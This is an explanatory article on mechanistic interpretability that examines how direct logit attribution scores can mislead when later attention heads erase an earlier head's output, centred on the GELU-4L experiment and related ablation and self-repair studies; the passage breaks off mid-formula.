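# Attention heads that erase earlier outputs, and the reliability of direct logit attribution

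## How direct logit attribution works and what it leaves out

Direct logit attribution (DLA) estimates how much each internal part of a language model favours one possible next word over another. It does this by passing that part's output alone straight through the model's last step. Researchers use DLA because it can score every part from a single run of the model on a text, called a "forward pass". In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to find the parts that favoured a user's instruction over a conflicting system instruction, and then edited the information flowing through those parts.

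DLA measures only a component's direct effect on the prediction. A component can also affect the prediction through later components that take its output as input, and DLA does not count those effects. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this omission matters a good deal. In a four-layer model, six components remove most of an earlier component's output, yet the earlier component still receives large DLA scores. The explanation depends on how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns text into a prediction.

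### The residual stream and what writes to it

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, each vector has 768 entries. The embedding vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position, and every later component adds its output to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself.

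Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It computes a "value" vector from the residual stream at each position, takes the weighted average of these vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on a single position. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, known as neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's original size. According to Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP with 3,072 neurons.

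Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the products, so it makes sense to talk about the output of a single head.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream and applies the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This yields a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The normalization step in GPT-2 is LayerNorm:

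LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / σ(x) + β

Here σ(x) is the standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are vectors of learned constants, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear operations, so applying them to a sum gives the same result as applying them to each term and then adding. Dividing by σ(x) is not linear, because σ depends on the whole vector.

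### From a sum to a score

Since every component only adds to the stream, the final residual stream at a given position is a plain sum:

x = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

where e is the embedding and each o is the output of one head or MLP at that position. DLA splits the prediction along the same lines.

Direct logit attribution normally splits a logit difference, the model's score for one candidate next token minus its score for another. For the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that raises both logits equally contributes zero, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between the names rather than how it knows that a name should come next. The logit difference also equals the difference between the two log probabilities. Probabilities are a poor choice because they do not add up across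 components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Call the two candidate tokens A and B, and let d be the unembedding vector of A minus that of B. The logit difference is then the dot product LN(x) · d, leaving aside any bias in the unembedding. Now hold σ at the value it took in the actual run. What remains of LayerNorm is linear, so the sum passes through it term by term:

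logit difference = N(e) · d + N(o₁) · d + … + N(oₙ) · d + constant

where N(o) = γ ⊙ (o − mean(o)) / σ

The DLA score of component i is its term, N(oᵢ) · d. The constant comes from β and is the same for every input, so it is not part of any component's score. With σ fixed, the scores and the constant add up exactly to the model's logit difference, which is part of the method's appeal.

An older technique called the logit lens applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the model, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. DLA applies the same operation to a single component's output.

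Fixing σ is harmless when the aim is only to divide up an observed logit difference. It becomes an approximation when the aim is to find what the output would have been without a component, because removing that component's term from the sum also changes σ. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculate the exact effect by applying the final normalization and unembedding to the full stream and to the stream minus the component's output, then taking the difference. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the DLA scores differed from the exact effect by about half its average size. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) simplifies further by replacing the local slope of the normalization with the identity, which in effect omits the normalization, and offers a variant to correct a bias in the scores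 of early-layer heads.

### Direct effects, total effects and how to measure them

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used terms from causal inference to define what such a score measures. A component's direct effect is its effect on the logits that passes through no later head or MLP. To compute it, one changes the component's output while keeping everything else in the model at its values from the original run. The total effect is the change in the logits when later components also respond to the change. The paper showed that, with the normalization scale fixed, applying the unembedding to a component's output gives exactly its direct effect relative to an output of zero.

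Measuring a component's total effect requires an intervention. The standard one is ablation, which replaces the component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. The choice of replacement affects the result. Nanda gives the example of an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. Later parts of the model may rely on it as a constant, so setting it to zero could break the model on every task, regardless of what information the small variation carried. Using an average avoids this problem, but the average can still be a value that the model never produces in normal use.

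Activation patching, the more general technique, replaces an internal value in one run with a value from another run, or with zero, and measures what changes. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves an activation from the first run, inserts it at one layer and position while the model processes the second prompt, and checks whether the answer moves toward "Paris". If it does, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the landmarks. Each patch needs a new forward pass, so testing every component one at a time takes far more computation than producing a table of DLA scores.

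A component's direct effect can be much smaller or much larger than its total effect. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the prediction at the last position, because its output can get there only through an attention head. When GPT-2 Small processes the sentence about John and Mary, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred. The model needs this information to answer "Mary", but DLA gives the heads' outputs at that position no score for the final prediction, so it understates their role. When later heads erase a component's output, DLA overstates that component's role.

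### Why a model might erase its own work

Elhage and colleagues raised the possibility of erasure in 2021, based on how many neurons share the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. All of these neurons have to communicate through the same vector. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons for 768 dimensions, before counting attention heads. Information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so the stream's dimensions should be in heavy demand.

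From this, Elhage and colleagues conjectured that some heads and neurons do "memory management": they read information that an earlier layer has written and write out its negative, which frees the space for other uses. They found hints of this in the weights. Some neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, so the neuron would reduce whatever activated it. Some attention heads attended mainly to the current token and had matrices with large negative eigenvalues, meaning that for certain directions the head writes back a negative multiple of what it reads. Elhage and colleagues noted that the same weights could instead serve to delete information only under certain conditions, which would be a more specific job than freeing space. They also did not show a particular component removing the output of another.

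For one attention head to erase the output of another, the first head's output has to reach the second. Elhage and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen. An earlier output can affect where a later head attends, or it can affect what the later head moves from there. The second case is V-composition, in which an earlier component's output enters the value input of a later attention head. If the attention weights and the normalization scale stay fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the residual streams it reads, so we can split that output into a part that comes from the earlier head and a part that comes from everything else. When the first part is close to the negative of what the earlier head wrote at the same position, the later head is an erasing head, and the earlier one is the writing head.

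DLA credits the later head with its entire output, without separating out the part that exists only because the earlier head wrote something. Elhage and colleagues had some reason to treat such two-head paths as a side issue, since ablating them made little difference in the two-layer model they studied, but they expected the paths to matter more in larger models. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in the preprint version of the paper by Janiak and colleagues, warned that DLA scores may be especially misleading for early components, because more layers follow them that can erase what they wrote.

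### A worked example

Suppose the final normalization has a fixed scale of 1, and consider the logit difference between two tokens, A and B. A writing head adds +2 in favour of A. A later erasing head copies the writing head's output with a factor of −0.9 and so adds −1.8. Everything else in the model adds +1 and does not depend on either head. The model's logit difference is 2 − 1.8 + 1 = 1.2. There are two ways to take the writing head out:

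| | Writing head | Erasing head | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +2 | −1.8 | +1 | 1.2 |
| Writing head removed from the final sum only | 0 | −1.8 | +1 | −0.8 |
| Writing head removed before the erasing head reads it | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1.0 |

Removing the writing head's output only from the final sum lowers the logit difference by 2. This is the head's direct effect, and DLA measures it correctly. The total effect is only 0.2, because removing the output before the erasing head reads it leaves that head with nothing to cancel. The intact model gives A about 3.3 times the probability of B, and without the writing head the ratio would be about 2.7. Taken as the total effect, the DLA score would greatly overstate this change, since subtracting 2 from the logit difference would make B the more likely token.

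DLA can measure the writing head's direct effect correctly, but a reader who treats that score as the head's importance would overestimate it by a factor of ten in this case. The erasing head's score of −1.8 could also suggest that it specifically suppresses token A, although it would erase anything the writing head produced. A real writing head may well still matter if components between the two heads use its output before the erasing head removes it. That contribution would appear in those components' scores and in the writing head's total effect, but not in the writing head's own DLA score.

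A large direct effect with a small total effect does not prove erasure, because self-repair can produce the same pattern. In self-repair, described by McGrath and colleagues, later components change what they write after an ablation and so partly restore the output. If the later head in the example instead wrote nothing in the intact model, giving a logit difference of 3, and added 1.8 only when the writing head was missing, ablating the writing head would again lower the difference by only 0.2. But the writing head would have supplied 2 of the 3 points in the original run, so its DLA score would describe that run well. Telling the two cases apart requires checking what the later head writes in the intact model.

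## The GELU-4L experiment: six heads that erase an earlier head's output

Janiak and colleagues looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model that Nanda trained for interpretability research. They found six attention heads in the third layer that cancel most of what one first-layer head writes to the residual stream.

GELU-4L follows the general design of GPT-2, with LayerNorm and a learned vector for each position in the text. It is named after GELU, the non-linear function in its MLPs. The residual stream has 512 dimensions, and each layer has eight attention heads. Nanda trained the model on 22 billion tokens, 80% from web text and 20% from Python code. Janiak and colleagues tested only GELU-4L, not any GPT-2 model such as GPT-2 XL.

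Janiak and colleagues first described the finding in a forum post on 30 August 2023 and released a preprint that October. They presented the work at an ICML workshop in 2024 and published the final paper at the BlackboxNLP workshop that November. The main result stayed the same, but the final paper omits two things that affect how much the experiment proves: a weak correlation reported in the forum post and an assumption stated in both 2023 versions.

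### Following one head's output through the model

To measure how much of a component's output remains in the residual stream, Janiak and colleagues defined the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here b is the component's output at one token position, ‖b‖ is the length of b, and a is the residual stream at the same position at some later point. A ratio of 1 means b is fully present in a. A ratio of 0 means nothing is left along b's direction, and a negative ratio means a points partly in the opposite direction to b.

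Suppose a head writes b = (2, 0) and the stream is then (2, 3). The ratio is 4/4 = 1, and the 3 in the other dimension doesn't affect it. If a later head adds (−1.8, 1), the stream becomes (0.2, 4) and the ratio drops to 0.1. The later head's own output has a ratio of −0.9 to b, which equals the change. The two are always equal because the ratio of a sum is the sum of the ratios. The same formula can show that an output has disappeared and which components removed it.

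Janiak and colleagues ran 300 random samples of the training data through the model and calculated the ratio for every attention head and MLP. They took medians over the samples and over the 1,024 token positions in each sample. The most striking results were for L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0). Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so layer 2 is the third layer.

The stream's ratio to L0H2's output is close to 0 before L0H2 writes anything. It rises to about 1 right after the layer-0 attention heads, but not exactly 1, because the outputs of that layer's other heads overlap slightly with L0H2's direction. The ratio stays near 1 through the rest of layer 0 and all of layer 1, then falls to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2.

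Six of the eight heads in layer 2, heads 2 to 7, consistently had negative ratios to L0H2's output, meaning they wrote in the opposite direction. The median ratio of their combined output was −0.907, so together they typically removed 90.7% of what L0H2 had written. The quartiles were −1.128 and −0.700, so they overshot by at least 12.8% in a quarter of cases and removed 70% or less in another quarter. The preprint attributes most of this variation to position in the text rather than the choice of text.

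The final paper's methods section gives a and b in the opposite order for this step. The order matters for repeating the measurement because the combined ratio is a share of L0H2's output only if that output is b.

L0H2's role in the model is less clear. According to the preprint, it resembles a head that carries information about a token's position in the text. That would explain why its output depends so little on the words themselves, which matters when interpreting its DLA scores.

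### Cutting the path between the heads

The six heads could have negative projection ratios without responding to L0H2, since they might write in the opposite direction whether or not L0H2 had written anything. To test whether they respond to it, Janiak and colleagues blocked V-composition, the path by which L0H2's output enters the six heads' value inputs. They subtracted L0H2's output from those inputs only. The heads' attention weights stayed the same, and every other component still received L0H2's output.

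With the path blocked, the median ratio after layer-2 attention was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the normal run. The ratios of the individual erasing heads also moved close to zero. Janiak and colleagues concluded that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on V-composition with L0H2. This is good evidence of a causal link. Self-repair can't be the explanation, because the six heads write against L0H2 even when nothing has been ablated.

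In the run with the path blocked, the ratio fell again after layer 2. Janiak and colleagues took this as a sign that later components also help erase the earlier head's output. They did not identify those components.

How the six heads manage to cancel L0H2 at the right position is a further puzzle. An attention head does not simply read the stream at its own position. The preprint gives the part of an erasing head's output that comes from L0H2 as:

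e(j) = [Σᵢ A(j, i) · LN(w(i))] W

Here w(i) is L0H2's output at position i, A(j, i) is the weight that the erasing head at position j gives to position i, LN is the normalization before layer 2, and W is the matrix that turns what the head reads into what it writes. The result uses a weighted average over many positions, but it has to cancel w(j), the output at one position. This could work if the erasing heads attend mostly to their own position, or if L0H2 writes similar vectors at all the positions they attend to. A head that carries positional information might well write such similar vectors, but Janiak and colleagues did not report which explanation holds.

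### From erased vectors to DLA scores

Heads can erase an output from the residual stream that never noticeably affected DLA scores, because a DLA score depends only on how the output lines up with particular tokens. Janiak and colleagues therefore compared the DLA scores of the writing and the erasure on ordinary text. They looked at the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens at each of roughly 30,000 positions in 30 random samples from the training data.

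Janiak and colleagues computed the DLA score of the writing head, L0H2, directly. Because the erasing heads also have other functions, the researchers first isolated the part of those heads' output that L0H2 caused. They ran the model normally and again with L0H2's output removed from the erasing heads' input, then applied DLA to the difference between the erasing heads' outputs in the two runs.

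The two sets of scores had a correlation of r = −0.702. The line of best fit had a slope of −0.613, so the erasure score was about 0.61 lower on average for each increase of 1 in L0H2's score for the leading token. Perfect erasure would give a correlation and a slope of −1.

The experiment thus produced three percentages that are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 90.7% | How much the six heads write against L0H2's output, as a share of that output, whatever their reason for writing it |
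| About 85% | How much of the erasure in layer 2 disappears when L0H2's output no longer reaches the six heads' value inputs |
| 61% | How much of L0H2's DLA score the isolated erasure offsets on average, for the model's top two tokens |

The 61% need not match the 90.7%. The projection ratio measures only the component along the direction of L0H2's output, while a DLA score measures the component along the direction that separates two tokens. An erasing head can cancel most of L0H2's output and still add a vector at right angles to it that favours one of the tokens. The 61% also excludes erasure that does not pass through V-composition and anything that components after the six heads remove.

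The amount of cancellation varies a good deal from position to position. The reported correlation and slope imply that the erasure scores vary about 87% as much as L0H2's scores (0.613 divided by 0.702). The sum of the two scores at each position would then vary about 73% as much as L0H2's score alone. The preprint describes the two contributions as mostly cancelling out, which is fair for the average slope, but the cancellation is much less dependable at individual positions.

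### Four prompts that make the score misleading

Janiak and colleagues also built examples in which L0H2's score would mislead someone studying a particular prediction. They searched for tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently lined up with the head's output, picked four, and wrote a prompt for each that made the token a natural continuation. The model ranked the chosen token first in all four cases.

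| Prompt | Most likely token | Second most likely | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| The first lines of a Python class, ending in `def` | `__` | `get` | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

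In the cupboard example, a logit difference of 1.07 means that the model gives "bottom" nearly three times the probability of "top". DLA attributes a substantial share of this difference to L0H2. Janiak and colleagues report in the preprint that the head's DLA scores ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 across the four prompts. Taken at face value, a contribution of that size multiplies the ratio of the leading token's probability to the second token's by between 1.28 and 2.7. Someone looking for the mechanism behind "bottom" could easily conclude that L0H2 detects the earlier mention of the top and promotes the alternative.

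If that were so, the score should depend on the sentence. Janiak and colleagues replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text of the same length, using 300 random examples, and recomputed its DLA score for "bottom" over "top". The score barely changed, so L0H2 favoured "bottom" at that position even when its input had nothing to do with cupboards. The same happened with the other three prompts.

For comparison, they repeated the test on four other heads that had the highest DLA scores on these prompts. Unrelated text changed those scores sharply, as expected of heads that use the words of the prompt. L0H2 is therefore unusual, and most high DLA scores in this model probably reflect something about the text.

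### What the unrelated-text test does not prove

The constant scores show that L0H2 does not respond to the content of the prompt. Janiak and colleagues concluded from them that L0H2 does not directly contribute to the four predictions, but a component that does not respond to the prompt can still affect the prediction. A head that always added 0.5 to the logit of "bottom" would make "bottom" more likely after every sentence, including the one about the cupboard. The head would have a direct effect on the prediction, although that effect would not explain how the model understood the sentence.

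The conclusion depends on the assumption that a component could not plausibly have a direct effect on these predictions based on position alone. The preprint states this assumption, but the final paper omits it and keeps the conclusion. The assumption is doubtful because some tokens are more common at certain points in a text, and a model could reasonably use position to adjust their scores.

With the normalization scale fixed, L0H2's DLA score is its direct effect. Later erasure can make the head's total effect small, but it does not change the direct effect. The evidence that erasure does this comes from the projection ratios and the blocked path, not from the unrelated text. If L0H2 writes much the same vector at a given position regardless of the text, and six heads normally remove most of it, its net contribution to "bottom" is probably much smaller than its score.

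The evidence supports only "probably" because the paper does not report the most direct check, which would be to remove L0H2's output for every later component and measure how much the model's actual preference for "bottom" changes. Janiak and colleagues removed it only from the value inputs of later heads, and measured the result as projection ratios and DLA scores. L0H2's total effect on the four predictions is therefore unknown, and could be large if components in layers 0 and 1 make important use of its output before the six heads erase it.

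The correlation of −0.702 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Janiak and colleagues calculated the isolated erasure from L0H2's own output, so the two scores share a source. The earlier steps had already shown that this part of the erasing heads' output points largely against L0H2's, which makes some negative correlation almost inevitable. The useful new information is how much of the score the erasure offsets.

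In the forum post, Janiak and colleagues had also compared L0H2's scores with the scores of the erasing heads' whole output. The correlation was only −0.159, so L0H2's score accounts for less than 3% of the variation in theirs. They suggested that the erasing heads perform many other tasks, which obscure the erasure. The weak correlation is compatible with strong erasure of L0H2, but the cancellation would be hard to spot in an ordinary table of DLA scores, which lists each head's whole output.

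It is also uncertain how often the problem arises. The four prompts show that it can occur, but Janiak and colleagues chose them because they would produce misleading scores, so they can't be used to estimate its frequency. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so a search is likely to find a few that align with almost any fixed vector. After scanning the whole model, the researchers examined the erasure of only one head's output in detail, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other components or to models of other sizes.

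The purpose of the erasure is also unknown. The paper's title calls it "memory management", after the conjecture by Elhage and colleagues, but Janiak and colleagues showed only that the six heads erase L0H2's output. They did not show which components use that output before it is erased, or that later components write anything new in its place, and they leave the question of how the freed space is used to future work. The six heads might instead keep a positional signal from biasing the final prediction towards tokens such as "bottom" and "Church".

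### Varying the prompts and adding activation patching

Janiak and colleagues did not propose a corrected version of DLA. They recommended two precautions for people who use it.

One approach is to test many prompts, especially prompts with different correct answers. Suppose L0H2 always adds 0.5 to the logit difference in favour of "bottom" over "top". It appears to help by 0.5 in a sentence where "bottom" is correct and to hurt by 0.5 in a matching sentence where "top" is correct, so its apparent contribution to the right answer averages zero over the two.

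Varying the prompts takes little work and would have exposed all four misleading examples. However, it works because L0H2's score is constant, and would work equally well if no later head erased anything. If a head wrote something different for each prompt, always in favour of the correct answer, and later heads erased it, the average score would stay high and varying the prompts would not reveal the problem.

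The other precaution Janiak and colleagues advised, which covers that case, is to use activation patching alongside DLA to measure a component's indirect effects as well as its direct effect. They expect these effects to cancel out when later heads erase a head's output, as nearly happened in the earlier worked example.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, used a similar combination on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small. Oskin scored individual neurons and attention channels by their direct contribution to a token's logit, then removed components and let the rest recompute. By the direct scores, 53 components carried 90% of a prediction, but only 13 were necessary, meaning that removing them changed the answer.

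Janiak and colleagues list the effect of erasure on activation patching among the questions still to be studied.

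## What happens when attribution scores are checked by intervention

An intervention can reveal two separate faults in a DLA score. The score may misstate the component's direct effect because it uses a fixed normalization scale, or it may get the direct effect right while later heads erase the component's output and make its total effect quite different. Correcting the normalization scale does not account for erasure.

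### How accurately DLA measures the direct effect

Baroni and colleagues measured the first fault in GPT-2 Small. Let r be the final residual stream, c the output of one attention head and U the unembedding. They compared two quantities:

exact direct effect = LN(r) · U − LN(r − c) · U

DLA score = LN_cached(c) · U

"Cached" means the normalization uses the scale from the original run. Baroni and colleagues calculated both for every head on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. They divided the average absolute gap between the two by the average absolute exact effect.

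| Version of GPT-2 Small | Normalized error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| After fine-tuning that removed LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

To remove LayerNorm, they replaced the divisor σ with a constant, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each change. This worked for all four GPT-2 models, up to GPT-2 XL, and made predictions only slightly worse, but they compared DLA with the exact effect only in GPT-2 Small. The error there must be zero because, with a constant divisor, subtracting c from the stream changes the logit by exactly c's own term.

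A formula from Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, helps explain why the error is so large in the original model. Suppose a head has a DLA score of a, and no later head or MLP responds when its output is set to zero. The logit L then changes by:

(g − 1) × L − g × a

Here g is the old normalization scale divided by the new one. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so g is slightly above 1 and the normalization amplifies what remains. With a logit of 15, a score of 0.5 and g = 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half the score. But if 0.5 is the head's share of a logit difference of 2, the difference falls by 0.47 with the same g, close to the score. Baroni and colleagues tested single logits, so their 49% may well overstate the error for the logit differences that DLA normally splits.

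DLA can also score a component too low. Some neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium, known as confidence neurons, have large output weights but move all logits by about the same amount, so their DLA scores for a logit difference are close to zero. These neurons lengthen the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a larger σ. This shrinks every logit difference and makes the model less confident. If a neuron raises σ by 10%, a logit difference of 2 falls to about 1.8.

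Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages. This made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm. The neurons' influence does not pass through any later head or MLP, so it is a direct effect that DLA misses.

Removing LayerNorm does not remove erasure, because a later head can still write the negative of an earlier head's output without dividing by σ. The earlier worked example assumed a fixed scale. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. Its accuracy did not improve without LayerNorm. They attributed this to the model's other non-linear parts.

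### How later layers respond to an ablation

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They calculated each attention and MLP layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token. They then replaced the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and measured the total effect.

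For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. It was expected to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. The two measures correlated well only in the late layers. Ablating early layers did a lot of damage, although they had almost no direct effect.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated the direct effects of the later layers during each ablation. They found two kinds of compensation. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, as layer 20 did after layer 18 was ablated. Late MLPs also lowered the top token's logit less than they had in the intact model. Only this second change is a sign of erasure, because the MLPs were already lowering the logit before the ablation. Together the two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit after ablations of middle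 layers.

Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and the smaller GPT-2 models. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

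Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the logit rose after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that contributed to self-repair and concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all of it.

One source of self-repair was the final normalization. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP within a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a last-layer head, yet these heads still showed self-repair. Across many layers, normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda treated this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values. They measured direct effects with the original normalization scale, so this part of self-repair is the same error in DLA that Baroni and colleagues later measured.

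The other mechanism was that individual neurons erased less. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens where that MLP compensated most. The neuron that compensated most usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the top neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the selected tokens.

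### Opposition in the intact model

An ablation only compares the model with and without a component, so it cannot show whether a later component switches on when something is missing or always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, distinguished these cases by changing the upstream signal in steps.

They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the model's preference for the correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to:

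a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Here m is the neuron's average activation over the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the original. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer separates true from false, and at λ = −1 it has its value from the partner statement.

At each setting, they measured how much a later component contributed to the correct answer. They gave the component the value it would have on the partner statement and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. This is a total effect, so unlike the two earlier studies' measurements of compensation, it does not depend on DLA. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1 the contribution was close to a straight line:

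E(λ) = own + γ × λ

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, most of them single neurons, and found that the slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68. It was negative for 52, which they call counterweights, and positive for 16. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the contributions at two settings in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

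In the intact Qwen model, one neuron lowered the preference for the correct answer by about 2.9 logits. According to its fitted line, removing the true-or-false signal from the core neurons would reduce this effect to about 1.8 logits. The difference of 1.1 logits would count as self-repair in an ablation study, although the neuron would only be opposing the signal less because the signal was weaker.

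Ahmad and colleagues also tested the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for sentences like the one about John and Mary. They varied the output of two layer-9 heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a copy-suppression head, which lowers the logit of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. Earlier work had labelled several of the others as backups.

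A component can have a negative slope and still support the correct answer. For example, a head could add 0.8 in the intact model and 1.0 when the signal disappears. A contribution that is negative before any intervention, like the Qwen neuron's, is stronger evidence that a component opposes the correct answer.

### Renormalization and the comparison with GELU-4L

Ahmad and colleagues found that renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in a counterweight's contribution. This seems to conflict with the figure of around 30% from Rushing and Nanda, but the two studies measured different things:

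| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text | Move core neurons towards or past their values on the opposite statement |
| What the percentage is a share of | The head's direct effect | The change in a later component's contribution |
| Where they measured it | Many heads in several models | Three selected neurons in three models, with 50 statement pairs each |

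Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, but swapping one activation for another doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues say their result does not contradict the earlier one. But it does show that renormalization cannot explain the counterweights. Renormalization multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it cannot change the contribution's sign, yet some counterweights changed sign when the researchers pushed the signal far enough.

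The erasing heads in GELU-4L already write against L0H2's output in the intact model, and they do so much less when that output no longer reaches their value inputs. Ablating L0H2 should therefore also reduce the erasure, and that reduction would look like self-repair.

The route may differ in GPT-2 Small, where the size of a head's slope correlated with how strongly its query weights aligned with the output of the two layer-9 heads. The value weights showed no such pattern. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from only ten heads. But query weights help determine where a head attends, so blocking V-composition alone could miss opposition that works by changing this.

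The evidence from Ahmad and colleagues also has limits. Their main experiment covers one task at one answer position. They chose components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general. A slightly curved line predicted the in-between settings better than a straight one, and the response levelled off outside the normal range. They also cannot rule out that other components switch on only after an ablation. The results make standing opposition a good explanation for much of the compensation they observed, but not for all self-repair.

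### Why ablation is not a neutral yardstick

These results make it harder to treat ablation as the true measure of a component's importance. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to 3 on both removes the difference between them. Setting it to 0 on the true statement moves it to λ = −3, twice as far from its original value as a full swap would. Later components then respond to a strong signal in the opposite direction.

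A head's average output can also differ from the neutral point for a particular sentence pair. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated where mean ablation would place the two layer-9 heads in GPT-2 Small, 40% of sentence pairs fell outside the normal range for one head and 8% for the other. The choice of replacement output also affects normalization. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M reduced the final normalization scale on every token they examined, while replacing its output with outputs from other text reduced the scale on about 91% of tokens.

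Ablation results can also depend on how the ablation is coded. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of setting one head's output to zero in a copying task. The simpler version acted after the attention layer had mixed the heads together, so it did not isolate a single head. Its results had almost no correlation with those of the correct version (r = 0.057), and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

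Ablating components one at a time, even correctly, can miss some that matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone placed a backup above another randomly chosen head 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main name-copying heads were removed raised this to 94%.

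Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalization scale fixed, avoiding zero ablation, or changing only the information that travels along one path, as the GELU-4L experiment did. They add that self-repair matters less when researchers only need to know whether a component is important. Incomplete repair rarely hides a very important head, but it can change whether a borderline head is judged important.

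### Using DLA and ablation together

When DLA and ablation disagree, the gap can itself be informative. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided it into parts using sentences like the one about John and Mary. They ablated retrieval heads, which find the correct name in the text and raise its logit, and then calculated:

fall in the logit difference = D − R − B − N

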